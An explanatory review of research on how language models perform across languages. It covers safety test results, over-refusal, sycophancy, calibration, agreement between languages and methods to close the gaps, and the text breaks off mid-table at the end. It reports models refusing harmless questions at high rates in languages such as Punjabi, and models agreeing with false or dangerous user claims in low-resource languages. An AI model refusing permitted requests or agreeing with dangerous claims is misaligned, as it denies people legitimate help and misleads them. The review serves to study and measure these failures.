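*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by AI safety institutes and other public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The participants tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The paper identifies the models only as Model A and Model B in its results.

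The full set had 699 prompts per language, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's safety instructions. Some prompts were harmless. A third model graded every answer, and people who knew the language checked the grades and replaced any they disagreed with.

On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. Results in most other languages, including well-resourced ones such as Japanese and Mandarin, were slightly worse than in English, but every language was within about 10–15% of the English result.

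Safety varied more between types of harm than the averages show. The models were weakest at resisting attempts to override their safety instructions. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model responded acceptably to these attempts only about half the time. In Swahili, the two models' scores differed by up to 31 points within a category, so the choice of model could matter more than the language.

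English was sometimes less safe than other languages. On privacy, it scored about 8% below the best other language for Model A and about 14% below for Model B. In English, the models often began with a warning about privacy and then gave information that could help someone invade it. On the Cantonese test, which covered only privacy and intellectual property, the English answer was the only acceptable one about as often as the Cantonese answer was.

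A lower score can mean more irrelevant answers rather than more dangerous ones, because an acceptable answer had to be both relevant and safe. When asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was someone's parent, one model gave a garbled life story, then switched to English to discuss where the actor Reese Witherspoon was born. This answer is useless, but it reveals no private information. The annotators added a "not applicable" label for cases that did not fit the original categories.

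Local law can also change what counts as safe. One prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's poem "The Waste Land". The Canadian team that graded the Cantonese answers pointed out that the poem's copyright in Canada expired in 2016. Refusing on copyright grounds there would therefore be over-refusal.

Human reviewers disagreed with the model judge on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, rates as large as the gap between languages. The most common disagreement was over answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful details, which the judge accepted. Even with the human checks, Vij and colleagues call their results only indicative, because they ran each language once and had few annotators.

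### Over-refusal in Indian languages

*IndicSafe* includes 125 harmless questions in each language, which help reveal over-refusal. The overall refusal rate on these questions was 4–9%, but some models refused far more often in particular languages. Mistral-7B v0.2 declined 61.6% in Punjabi, 30.4% in Bengali and 24.0% in Odia. Qwen1.5-7B, another small and fairly old model, declined 33.6% in Hindi, although Hindi has much more text online than Punjabi. Meta's newer Llama 4, from 2025, also declined 23.2% in Telugu.

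Although Mistral-7B refused so many harmless questions, 45.5% of its answers across all prompts and languages were unsafe, the second-highest share of the ten models. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri note that refusing harmless questions can result from poor instruction-following as well as excessive caution. A model that cannot interpret a Punjabi request may refuse it for that reason, and stricter safety training would not help.

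Their main finding is that only 12.8% of prompts received the same safety label in all twelve languages. But as with factual answers, a few errors are enough to make full agreement rare. In a sample of 400 answers, the researchers found that GPT-4o had labelled 33 unsafe answers safe and 15 harmless ones unsafe, an error rate of 12%. If such errors were independent, all twelve labels for a prompt would be correct only about 22% of the time (0.88¹²), so a perfectly consistent model could appear inconsistent on most prompts.

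The labels also mix safety with language ability. The researchers told GPT-4o to label any factually incorrect answer unsafe, so a wrong capital for Kerala would get the same label as a slur. They also cut answers off at 200 tokens, a limit that answers in non-Latin scripts can reach sooner. In one of their examples, GPT-4o labelled a Kannada answer ambiguous partly because it was incomplete.

Still, differences between models are too large for labelling errors to explain. Grok-3 gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of prompts, and Qwen1.5-7B to 49.5%. Answers were more often safe in Hindi and Marathi, while Odia, Kannada and Punjabi had more refusals and ambiguous answers. The tables do not include English scores, so they cannot show how much less safe each model was in these languages than in English.

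### Agreeing with false or dangerous claims

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six open-weight models with 7 to 24 billion parameters in 38 languages. The prompts covered 33 topics, from entertainment to illegal activities. For each prompt, the researchers wrote one reply that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused. They then measured which reply the model found more likely, using the average log-probability of its tokens:

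score = (log *P*(token 1) + log *P*(token 2) + … + log *P*(token *N*)) / *N*

Each token's probability depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. Dividing by *N*, the number of tokens, keeps a long reply from scoring lower just because it is long. If the agreeing reply scored higher, the model counted as sycophantic on that prompt.

The table shows how often this happened in 19 high-resource languages, 14 low-resource ones and five that are almost absent from post-training data, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese. Shah and colleagues classify Hindi as low-resource, although some other studies rank it higher.

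| Model | High-resource (%) | Low-resource (%) | Almost absent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1 | 31.5 | 35.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3 | 42.5 | 45.2 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3 | 46.6 | 55.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0 | 52.8 | 57.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0 | 26.9 | 39.2 |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5 | 19.5 | 56.8 |

All six models preferred the agreeing reply most often in the third group. The increase from the first group to the third was about the same for dangerous topics as for neutral ones. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it was 19.8 points on dangerous topics and 18.2 on neutral ones. Several models preferred the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

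Many of these rates are close to 50%, the rate expected from random choice. Mistral 7B may therefore be unable to tell the replies apart in Khmer, rather than more sycophantic. This would also explain why the type of topic made so little difference. Random choice cannot easily explain the rates above 70%, although a preference for the wording of one reply could. The model failed to favor the safe reply in either case, but the remedy may depend on the cause.

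Shah and colleagues suggest that tokenization is a cause, because agreement was generally more common in languages whose words the tokenizer splits into many pieces. These languages also tend to have less training text, so the correlation doesn't separate the effect of tokenization from that of limited training data. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, which developers adapted to Indian languages, showed almost no gap between the first two groups. Targeted training therefore probably helps, but this result doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the tokenizer.

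The test measures which of two ready-made replies a model prefers, so it does not show what the model would write by itself. A user might get a third kind of answer, such as a vague one or one in the wrong language.

### What developers report about newer models

Results by language are scarce for the strongest proprietary models. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports "minimal differences" between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. Overall, the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests and declined 0.06% of harmless ones, compared with 99.27% and 0.71% for the older Opus 4.6.

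None of those seven languages is low-resource by Aziz and colleagues' standard, which is a share of web pages below 0.1%. The results are therefore good evidence for Hindi or Korean but weak evidence for Yoruba or Khmer. "Minimal" could also describe the difference between a model giving harmful answers to 1% of requests in one language and 3% in another.

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. These are overall results, so they do not measure how often the model fails in a particular language such as Yoruba.

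### Registering harm without refusing

Aziz and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in 23 languages to study the cause of weak refusals. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. They refused 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource group. The table compares two of the models in four of these languages.

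| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, harmful requests refused (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, harmless requests refused (%) | Gemma-2-9B, harmful requests refused (%) | Gemma-2-9B, harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 22.9 | 9.0 | 86.2 | 1.0 |
| Amharic | 4.4 | 5.4 | 72.7 | 14.4 |
| Sinhala | 41.4 | 11.6 | 67.0 | 5.8 |
| Yoruba | 43.5 | 39.8 | 66.6 | 30.4 |

Qwen refused more harmful requests in Yoruba than in Swahili, but in Yoruba it also refused almost as many harmless requests as harmful ones. Its higher refusal rate in Yoruba is therefore little evidence of better judgment. Gemma distinguished harmful from harmless requests well in Swahili but much less well in Yoruba.

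A model may answer a harmful request because it does not understand it, or because it registers the harm but still does not refuse. The answer can look the same in both cases. Aziz and colleagues therefore examined the models' internal representations. For requests in ten high-resource languages, they averaged the internal numbers for harmful requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The result is a direction, *v*, that points from harmless to harmful. After scaling *v* to length 1, they scored each new request by how far its representation, *h*, extends in that direction:

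harmfulness score = *h* · *v*

In low-resource languages, harmful requests still usually scored higher than harmless ones. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. It was above 0.85 in most languages, including some where the model seldom refused.

But harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Suppose a model tends to refuse when the score is above 6. If harmful requests average 8 in English and harmless ones average 2, the model will refuse most of the harmful requests. If the averages in Swahili are 5 and 1, the model will answer most of the harmful requests because they score below 6, even though the scores still clearly separate them from harmless ones.

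An experiment supports this account. When Aziz and colleagues artificially strengthened the harm signal, the models refused more harmful requests in low-resource languages. Those languages needed a larger boost than high-resource ones, as expected if their signal was weaker to begin with.

Earlier researchers attributed the gap to poor understanding, which would keep the model from distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. This explanation remains plausible for some failures. In the joint exercise, models sometimes produced nonsense in Telugu, and on the mathematics problems, misunderstanding caused most of Qwen3-4B's errors in Swahili.

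A high AUC also does not prove that a model understood the whole request. The model might react to a word such as "bomb" without recognizing whether the user wants to build one or read about one in a history book. Poor understanding could also weaken the signal, so both accounts may be partly right. The evidence rules out only the claim that the models have no information about harm in these languages, which is the strongest version of the older view.

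The failures that remained after the researchers strengthened the signal also differed by model. They used a small classifier to decide which requests should get the stronger signal. In Gemma, 94% of the remaining failures were harmful requests that the classifier had missed. In Qwen, 68% were requests that the classifier had correctly marked as harmful but that the model answered despite the stronger signal.

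The evidence comes from three small models released in 2024, and larger ones may work differently. GPT-4o-mini identified the refusals. Its labels matched human labels on 92.5% of 600 answers, but it tended to count too many answers as refusals.

### What refusal training achieves and costs

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested whether developers need to teach refusal separately in each language. They created more than 4,000 examples in each of 12 European languages. Every example contains a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer. They used direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model's weights to make the refusal more likely relative to the harmful answer.

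The researchers started from versions of Llama 3.1 that other developers had altered to stop refusing requests. Before the new training, the 8-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers to 59.4% of the test requests and the 70-billion-parameter version to 67.9%. The table shows the rates after different kinds of training, with the ordinary Llama models for comparison. The six "lower-resource" languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, all with far more text online than Yoruba or Khmer.

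| Training | 8B, higher-resource (%) | 8B, lower-resource (%) | 70B, higher-resource (%) | 70B, lower-resource (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama 3.1 | 2.0 | 18.5 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| English only | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| All languages except English | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All 12 languages | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

For the larger model, training in all 12 languages worked best. After English-only training, it still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. The 12-language training may have worked better partly because it used 12 times as many examples as the English-only training.

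The smaller model's results do not fit the conclusion that English training is insufficient. Averaged over all 12 languages, the model gave harmful answers to 2.5% of requests after English-only training and 3.5% after training in all 12 languages. Training examples in the user's language were not always the most effective either. After training only in Latvian, the model gave harmful answers to 8.1% of Latvian requests, compared with 6.2% after training only in English.

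However, English-only training made the smaller model much more likely to reply in the wrong language. In German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, the share of replies in the user's language fell by almost 40%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has a similar problem. It gave harmful answers to no more than 2% of the requests, but nearly always refused with the same English sentence. A Latvian speaker who can't read English may not understand why the model refused.

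Training in all 12 languages slightly reduced average accuracy on Global-MMLU, from 52.4% to 52.0% for the smaller model and from 73.0% to 72.7% for the larger one. This average covers nine of the training languages plus Chinese and Korean. The largest drops were about 0.7 points, in Korean for the smaller model and Lithuanian for the larger one. Writing quality declined more. In the lower-resource languages, a model judge rated the smaller model's replies as less fluent and less grammatical after training.

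The gains in safety may be smaller outside this test. Language models wrote all the requests and answers, and two of the models that graded the final answers had also helped select the training examples. The training may therefore have partly taught Llama to give answers that those two models rate well. It may also have made Llama refuse harmless requests, since the preferred answer in every training example was a refusal. The main results do not include a refusal rate for harmless requests, and a model that refused everything would have scored a perfect 0% on the harmful ones.

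## What can a reader infer from fluency, confidence or agreement between languages?

Someone who asks a model a question in Mongolian rarely has test results for Mongolian. They can see whether the answer reads well and how confident it sounds, or judge the model by its record in English. If they know another language, they can also ask again in that language.

A signal of this kind is evidence only if it occurs more often with right answers than with wrong ones. The ratio between the two rates determines how much it should change the reader's estimate:

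odds of being right after the signal = odds before × P(signal | right) / P(signal | wrong)

Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right, and 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones are fluent. A fluent answer then has about an 81% chance of being right, and a clumsy answer has about a 67% chance.

### Fluent text

*Left Behind* (Beibitkhan, 2026) compared eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the same 50 questions in English, Kazakh and Mongolian. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded every answer, giving up to two points each for accuracy, fluency and completeness. The table shows the average scores as percentages of the maximum.

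| | English | Kazakh | Mongolian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.5 | 65.5 | 62.7 |
| Fluency | 100.0 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| Completeness | 93.6 | 76.1 | 71.8 |
| Total | 90.7 | 76.9 | 74.0 |

The total score was 13.8 points lower in Kazakh than in English and 16.7 points lower in Mongolian. Average fluency fell by 11.0 points in Kazakh and 12.5 in Mongolian, almost as much as accuracy, although Beibitkhan concludes that the models still sounded natural while getting more facts wrong.

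One model, Aya Expanse, caused most of the drop in fluency. It often wrote Kyrgyz instead of Kazakh, which earned no fluency points, and its Mongolian was garbled. Its total score in Mongolian was 4.7%, so its fluency score there can't have been higher than about 14%. The other seven models must therefore have averaged at least 98% for fluency in Mongolian. Their average total score still fell by about 8 points, almost entirely because their answers were less accurate and less complete.

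For those seven models, fluency was almost no help in telling right Mongolian answers from wrong ones, because nearly every answer was fluent. The same was true in English, where all eight models had perfect fluency scores but averaged 78.5% accuracy. Bad writing is more informative. For example, a Kazakh speaker who gets a reply in Kyrgyz has good reason to distrust it.

The study is small, with ten questions in each of five categories, and a single researcher ran it. The fluency scores come from a language model, and Burkert and colleagues found that models tend to accept incorrect sentences. A native speaker might notice mistakes the grader missed, which would make fluency a somewhat better signal than these scores suggest.

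Fluent answers can also contain hallucinations, which are statements the model made up. Findings differ on whether these are more common in low-resource languages. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, tested five models in English, Danish, German and Icelandic and found consistently higher rates in the lower-resource languages, particularly Icelandic. Up to 60% of answers from the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, contained at least one hallucination. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) covered 30 languages and, after adjusting for answer length, found no apparent link between how much digital text a language has and its hallucination rate.

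Both studies used trained detectors to find hallucinations, and errors in the detectors could explain the conflict. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) found that detectors trained in English work less well in other languages, although training in several languages narrows the difference. The 30-language study compared its estimates with human labels in only five languages, all high-resource. A fluent answer can contain invented facts in any language, but it is unclear whether this is more likely in a low-resource language.

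### A model's confidence

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. In a well-calibrated model, 80% of the answers with 80% confidence are right. A common measure sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the mismatch, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives half its answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and gives the other half with 60% confidence and gets 50% right. Its calibration error is ½ × 20 + ½ × 10, or 15 points.

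A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence does not help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that guesses among four options and always has 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. The AUC here is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, so it measures how well confidence separates the two.

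Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, measured both for eight families of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used the probability of the model's chosen option as the measure of its confidence. The table shows results for three of the families on MMLU questions in English and 14 other languages.

| Model | Calibration error, English (points) | Calibration error, other languages (points) | AUC, English | AUC, other languages |
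|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 4.6 | 23.1 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Aya | 20.7 | 26.8 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 | 12.1 | 13.7 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

In all eight model families, confidence separated right from wrong answers less well outside English, even in Qwen3, whose calibration error hardly changed. Llama 3 was underconfident outside English, while Aya was overconfident in every language. A reader therefore can't correct for language with a simple rule, such as always subtracting ten points.

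A low calibration error can be misleading, as Llama 3's results in Yoruba show. Its error was only 8.2 points, compared with 25.8 in German, but it answered just 27.4% of the Yoruba questions correctly, and guessing would be expected to get 25%. The error was low because the model's confidence was roughly as low as its accuracy. With an AUC of 0.58, that confidence gave little indication of which answers were right.

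Post-training may contribute to overconfidence. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that training models to follow instructions in high-resource languages could make them significantly more confident in low-resource ones, with little or no gain in accuracy.

Most users do not see these probabilities, but they can ask a model to state its confidence. In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026), models rated how difficult texts were to read and stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 9. Their confidence was slightly lower for texts in other languages than for English texts, but it rarely fell below 7, even for Greek textbooks, whose difficulty they judged poorly. On this task, a reader could have inferred very little about a rating's accuracy from a stated confidence of 8.

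### How readers respond to confident wording

The wording of an answer can also express confidence, with phrases such as "I think" or "I am 100% sure". In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied how models use such phrases and how people react to them. They gave three models from 2024 the same 7,494 MMLU questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin and told them to express a degree of certainty.

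In a separate experiment, 45 bilingual speakers of English and each of three other languages saw difficult geography questions with the beginning of a model's answer. They chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. The table compares the models' error rates with how often people relied on strongly worded answers. The error rates for all answers are calculated from the models' accuracy.

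| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all answers wrong (%) | 19.0 | 23.7 | 22.2 | 22.9 |
| GPT-4o, strongly worded answers wrong (%) | 11.3 | 16.0 | 15.4 | 14.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all answers wrong (%) | 40.6 | 62.8 | 77.0 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, strongly worded answers wrong (%) | 38.0 | 62.7 | 76.8 | 69.6 |
| Participants relied on strong wording (%) | 66.3 | 54.5 | 61.9 | 78.9 |

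GPT-4o's strong wording was modest evidence of a right answer in all four languages, since its strongly worded answers had an error rate seven or eight percentage points below the model's average. Outside English, Llama 3.1 8B's strong wording was almost no evidence of a right answer, because its strongly worded answers were wrong about as often as the rest. Readers therefore cannot tell from a phrase alone whether it is evidence of a right answer, because that can depend on the model.

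Readers also interpret the phrases differently in each language. GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese, using weak expressions in 59% of its answers. But Japanese speakers relied on every type of wording, including hedges, more in Japanese than in English, so the extra hedging protected them less than it might seem to.

Rathi and colleagues multiply the reliance rate by the error rate to estimate how often someone would accept a strongly worded answer that is wrong. For GPT-4o, the result is 7.5% in English, 9.6% in German and 11.7% in Japanese. These figures cover only strongly worded answers, which made up 42% of all answers in English, 53% in German and no more than 41% in Japanese. As a share of all answers, the risk is about 3.1% in English, about 5.1% in German and at most 4.8% in Japanese, so German ranks above Japanese when all answers are counted. The calculation assumes that people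 rely equally on right and wrong answers and behave the same way on exam questions as on geography trivia.

Rathi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on answers with no expression of confidence or doubt even more than on strongly worded ones, and models seldom expressed doubt unless instructed to. None of these experiments covered a low-resource language.

### When two languages agree

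A bilingual reader can ask the same question in both languages and compare the answers. Suppose each answer has an 80% chance of being right, a wrong answer is equally likely to be any of ten options, and errors in the two languages are independent. The two ways to agree then have these probabilities:

both right = 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

same wrong answer = 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/10 = 0.004

If the answers agree, the probability that they are right is 0.64 / 0.644, or about 99%. Agreement is strong evidence here because independent errors rarely produce the same wrong answer. On a yes-or-no question, any two wrong answers match, so agreement raises the probability only to 0.64 / 0.68, or about 94%.

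Now suppose the model makes some of the same errors in both languages. Both answers are right in 70% of cases, and both give the same wrong answer in 10%. In the remaining 20%, only one answer is right, and each language has the right answer in half of those cases. The model is still right 80% of the time in each language, but when its answers agree, they are right only 87.5% of the time (0.70 / 0.80).

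Philosophers have discussed the same problem with human witnesses. In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), C. I. Lewis argued that several unreliable witnesses can make a story highly probable if they tell it independently, because they would be unlikely to invent the same details. Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) describes a person who buys several copies of the same morning newspaper to check that its report is true, although the copies are not independent.

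When one model gives the same answer in two languages, the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent witnesses. Both answers come from the same weights, and the model may have learned them from the same text. If many English pages give a false date, the model may repeat it in Swahili, and the two answers will agree because they share the error.

But answers in two languages may depend partly on different texts, because models often fail to carry facts from one language to another. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) used models as judges and found that the share of cases with at least one right judgment kept growing as researchers added languages, while repeated judgments in a single language soon added little. This measures useful variation among the judgments, but not whether a reader could pick out the right one.

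For *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning questions to six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and compared the English answers with those in Chinese and Spanish.

| Result | Pairs of answers |
|---|---|
| Both right | 11,176 |
| Same wrong answer | 225 |
| Different wrong answers | 137 |
| Only one right | 1,318 |

A single answer was right about 92% of the time, and answers that agreed were right 98% of the time. However, both answers were wrong in 362 pairs, compared with about 80 expected if errors were independent.

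When the two answers differed, one chosen at random was right only 45% of the time. Different answers to a factual question are therefore a much better reason to check than matching answers are to stop checking.

The 98% figure is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use. The filters removed about 29% of the questions, including those that models got right in fewer than two of seven languages. Those questions are the most likely to produce shared errors. The figure may also be high because Chinese and Spanish have plenty of text.

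Comparing the reasoning behind two matching answers helps a little in detecting shared errors. Sun and colleagues scored how similar the individual steps were. The least similar quarter of the matching pairs contained 44% of the shared errors, against 25% expected by chance. Even in that quarter, only about 3.5% of the pairs were wrong. Dissimilar steps mostly indicated a hard question, and the steps behind right answers differed almost as much as those behind wrong answers to equally hard questions.

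A bias towards one answer can also produce agreement between languages. *FirmCORE* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether pairs of companies had an opportunity to work together. In Chinese, Gemma 3 12B answered yes for about 96% of the pairs, although only 35% of them had such an opportunity, and only about 38% of its answers were right. If it answered yes as often in English, its answers in the two languages would still match for at least 92% of the pairs.

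A second model's answer may not be independent of the first's either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to share more of their errors.

### How far a good record in English reaches

People may carry their opinion of a model from one language to another. In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), people who had first used a writing assistant in Spanish relied on it less when they later wrote in English. A reader makes a similar inference when they trust a model in Tamil because it has done well in English.

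Such inferences can be judged like readings from a measuring instrument, which are accurate enough only under certain conditions, called its range of validity. Checks at some points support readings elsewhere only if there is reason to think that the instrument works the same way there. If a mercury thermometer is correct at 0°C and 100°C, it can also be trusted at 50°C, because mercury expands almost evenly between those temperatures. At −45°C mercury is solid and the thermometer fails, but checks between 0°C and 100°C would not reveal this.

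Checks in English can miss this kind of failure in language models. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied 25 models that make decisions for other software, such as which tool to use or whether a request is harmful. The software accepts a decision only if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. The researchers set each model's threshold so that 95% of the accepted decisions in English were correct, then used the same threshold in 13 other languages.

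| Language | Average loss of accuracy compared with English (points) | Accepted answers that were right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Malay | 1.6 | 93.8 |
| German | 1.7 | 93.6 |
| Hindi | 4.8 | 91.3 |
| Swahili | 7.3 | 90.6 |
| Tamil | 7.8 | 90.0 |

In Tamil, errors among accepted answers rose from 5% to 10%. Outside English, the models' confidence fell on average only about half as much as their accuracy.

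A model can do well in several languages and still do poorly in Tamil. Models built on Alibaba's Qwen3.8 did about as well as models built on Google's Gemma 4 in German, Spanish and Malay, but in Tamil all eight of them lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points, while the other 17 models lost between 2.9 and 5.7. Results in one low-resource language can also be a poor guide to results in another. The two models built on Qwen3.5 lost roughly 9 points in Swahili but only 4.6 in Tamil.

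The best reason to trust a model in a language is a test in that language. Du and colleagues used 50 labelled questions per language to reset the threshold for accepting answers, and an average of 93.7% of accepted answers were then right. With 200 questions, the average was 94.7%. The higher threshold also meant rejecting more answers. To restore 95% accuracy, they could accept only 60% of answers in Tamil, compared with 85% in English.

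Such a test replaces the English record more than it extends it. Where no test exists, good results for the same model in related languages with the same script and a similar amount of text give some support. Those results should come from the same kind of task. Across the 13 languages, the models lost almost no accuracy when identifying a text's topic, but lost 9.8 points when judging whether one statement follows from another.

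The test questions should also resemble what people write. In all 23 comparisons, the models did better on questions translated by a language model than on human translations of the same questions. On a Tamil reading test, scores were 15.3 points lower than in English with human translations and 6.2 points lower with the language model's. Success on machine-translated questions is therefore weaker evidence of how well a model will handle questions from Tamil speakers.

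Evidence from inside a model could show that it works similarly in two languages. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a small classifier to predict from Qwen3-8B's internal representations whether its French answers were right. Without further training, the classifier did as well on Spanish answers to the same open-ended questions as on French ones, with an AUC of 0.82, but less well on Polish answers, with 0.73. The model's internal signs of a right answer were thus partly shared between languages. But the classifier's calibration error rose from 12 points in French to 20 in Spanish and 24 in Polish, so the same score did not indicate the same chance of a right answer in each language.

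*CrossHallu* (2026) tested a similar transfer between English and Arabic and found that its success depended on the model. Such checks require access to a model's internal representations, which ordinary users of commercial models do not have.

The comparison with instruments has limits because languages, unlike temperatures, don't lie on a single scale where a reading can fall between two checks. Tamil is close to Hindi in geography, to Malayalam in grammar and to neither in script. English is not a neutral reference point either. The strongest models recall many local facts better in the local language, so their results in English can underestimate how well they do in that language.

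Developers keep changing their models, so a check of one version may be a poor guide to the next, even when both have the same base model. The original Qwen3.5, for example, had a weakness in Tamil that the two models built on it did not share.

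## What narrows the gaps, and at what cost?

A user who gets poor answers in Japanese can change how they ask. A developer who has the model's weights can also adjust its internal representations while it answers, or train it further. Most of these methods take extra computation, and some improve performance on one language or task but reduce it on another.

### Asking through another language

The simplest method is to tell the model to translate the question into English, answer it in English and translate the answer back. Diskind and colleagues tested this on ECLeKTic, whose facts are prominent in only one language, and CLIKE, whose facts appear in Wikipedia in every language tested. The instructions were always in the language of the question, and the models had no access to documents or web search.

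| Method | CLIKE, right answers (%) | ECLeKTic, right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 54.6 | 38.4 |
| Reason in the question's language | 62.1 | 44.6 |
| Translate into English and back | 66.2 | 47.6 |
| Let the model choose a language | 70.4 | 53.1 |
| Reason 13 times in the question's language, then combine | 61.2 | 50.6 |
| Reason once in each test language, then combine | 72.3 | 54.0 |
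| Let the model choose a language 13 times, then combine | 75.0 | 59.3 |

Going through English raised accuracy on CLIKE by 11.6 points over direct answers, but reasoning in the question's own language raised it by 7.5. The switch to English therefore accounts for only about 4 points on CLIKE and 3 on ECLeKTic. The switch helped some languages much more than others. In Japanese, accuracy on CLIKE was 39.3% with direct answers, 52.6% with reasoning in Japanese and 67.2% when going through English.

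Going through English works poorly for some local facts, as the exam questions in *INCLUDE-2.0* also suggest. One model was asked in Italian where the Argentine lawyer Rubén Saúl Stiglitz studied. When it went through English, it named the University of Buenos Aires, a plausible but wrong answer. When it could choose the language, it chose Spanish because of his name and correctly answered the National University of La Plata.

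One method is to ask the model to name the language in which the information is most likely to exist, translate the question into that language, answer it and translate the answer back. This also helps English speakers, raising accuracy on English questions in CLIKE from 66.5% to 75.5%.

The gains may be smaller with current models. Diskind and colleagues found improvements in all six models they tested, but they used models from 2024 and 2025 and turned off Gemini 2.5 Flash's built-in reasoning. A model that already reasons before answering, often in English, has less to gain from an instruction to do so.

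Elhady and colleagues found that translating mathematics problems into English before solving them brought only small average gains, and Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in Swahili fell from 19.8% to 11.4%. A mistranslation can turn the problem into a different one, which the model may then solve correctly.

### Combining several answers

Someone can also ask the same question in several languages and take the most common answer. A separate conversation for each language is better, because when Diskind and colleagues had models go through several languages within one reply, the answer stayed the same after the first language in 99% of cases.

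Thirteen runs cost roughly 13 times as much as one, and part of the accuracy gain comes from repetition alone. On ECLeKTic, 13 runs in the question's own language raised accuracy from 44.6% to 50.6%, while letting the model choose a language for each run raised it to 59.3%. On CLIKE, a majority vote over repeated runs in one language did not help, so nearly all of the gain came from using other languages.

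A vote fails when only one or two languages lead to the right answer. For 79.3% of the ECLeKTic questions, at least one of the runs in different languages was right, but the combined answer was right for only 54.0%, even though the method used to combine answers can select a minority answer. Some of the unused right answers were probably lucky guesses, which no method could reliably pick out.

### Supplying a source

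If a document contains the answer, adding it to the prompt can help more than any change of language. Adding the original article raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's ECLeKTic score by about 60 points, even though the article was usually in a different language from the question. Users may therefore not need to translate the source.

Asking a small model in the language of the source is safer, because the small models that Ki and colleagues tested did worse when the question and source were in different languages. The method also requires finding the right document, which is the step where the news chatbots failed most often.

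### Steering a model while it answers

A developer can change a model's internal representations during an answer without changing its weights. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. Suppose the model usually gives Boris Spassky's citizenship as Russian in English but French in Spanish. The model receives an English question with both options, and the researcher compares its internal representation, *h*, for each choice. Averaging the differences over many such questions gives a steering vector:

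*v* = average of (*h* for the Spanish preference − *h* for the English preference)

During later answers, the program adds this vector to the representation at one layer, multiplied by a chosen strength *m*:

new *h* = *h* + *m* × *v*

Finding a good steering setting required testing 15 strengths at each of the 48 layers. The study compared steering with a persona prompt, which told the model to answer from the perspective of people who speak the target language, and with a small addition to the weights, trained with direct preference optimization to favor the target language's answer. The table shows the Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's answers to English questions and its answers in the target language, for one way of selecting the training pairs. A lower number means a closer match.

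| Target language | Unchanged model | Persona prompt | Steering | Extra training |
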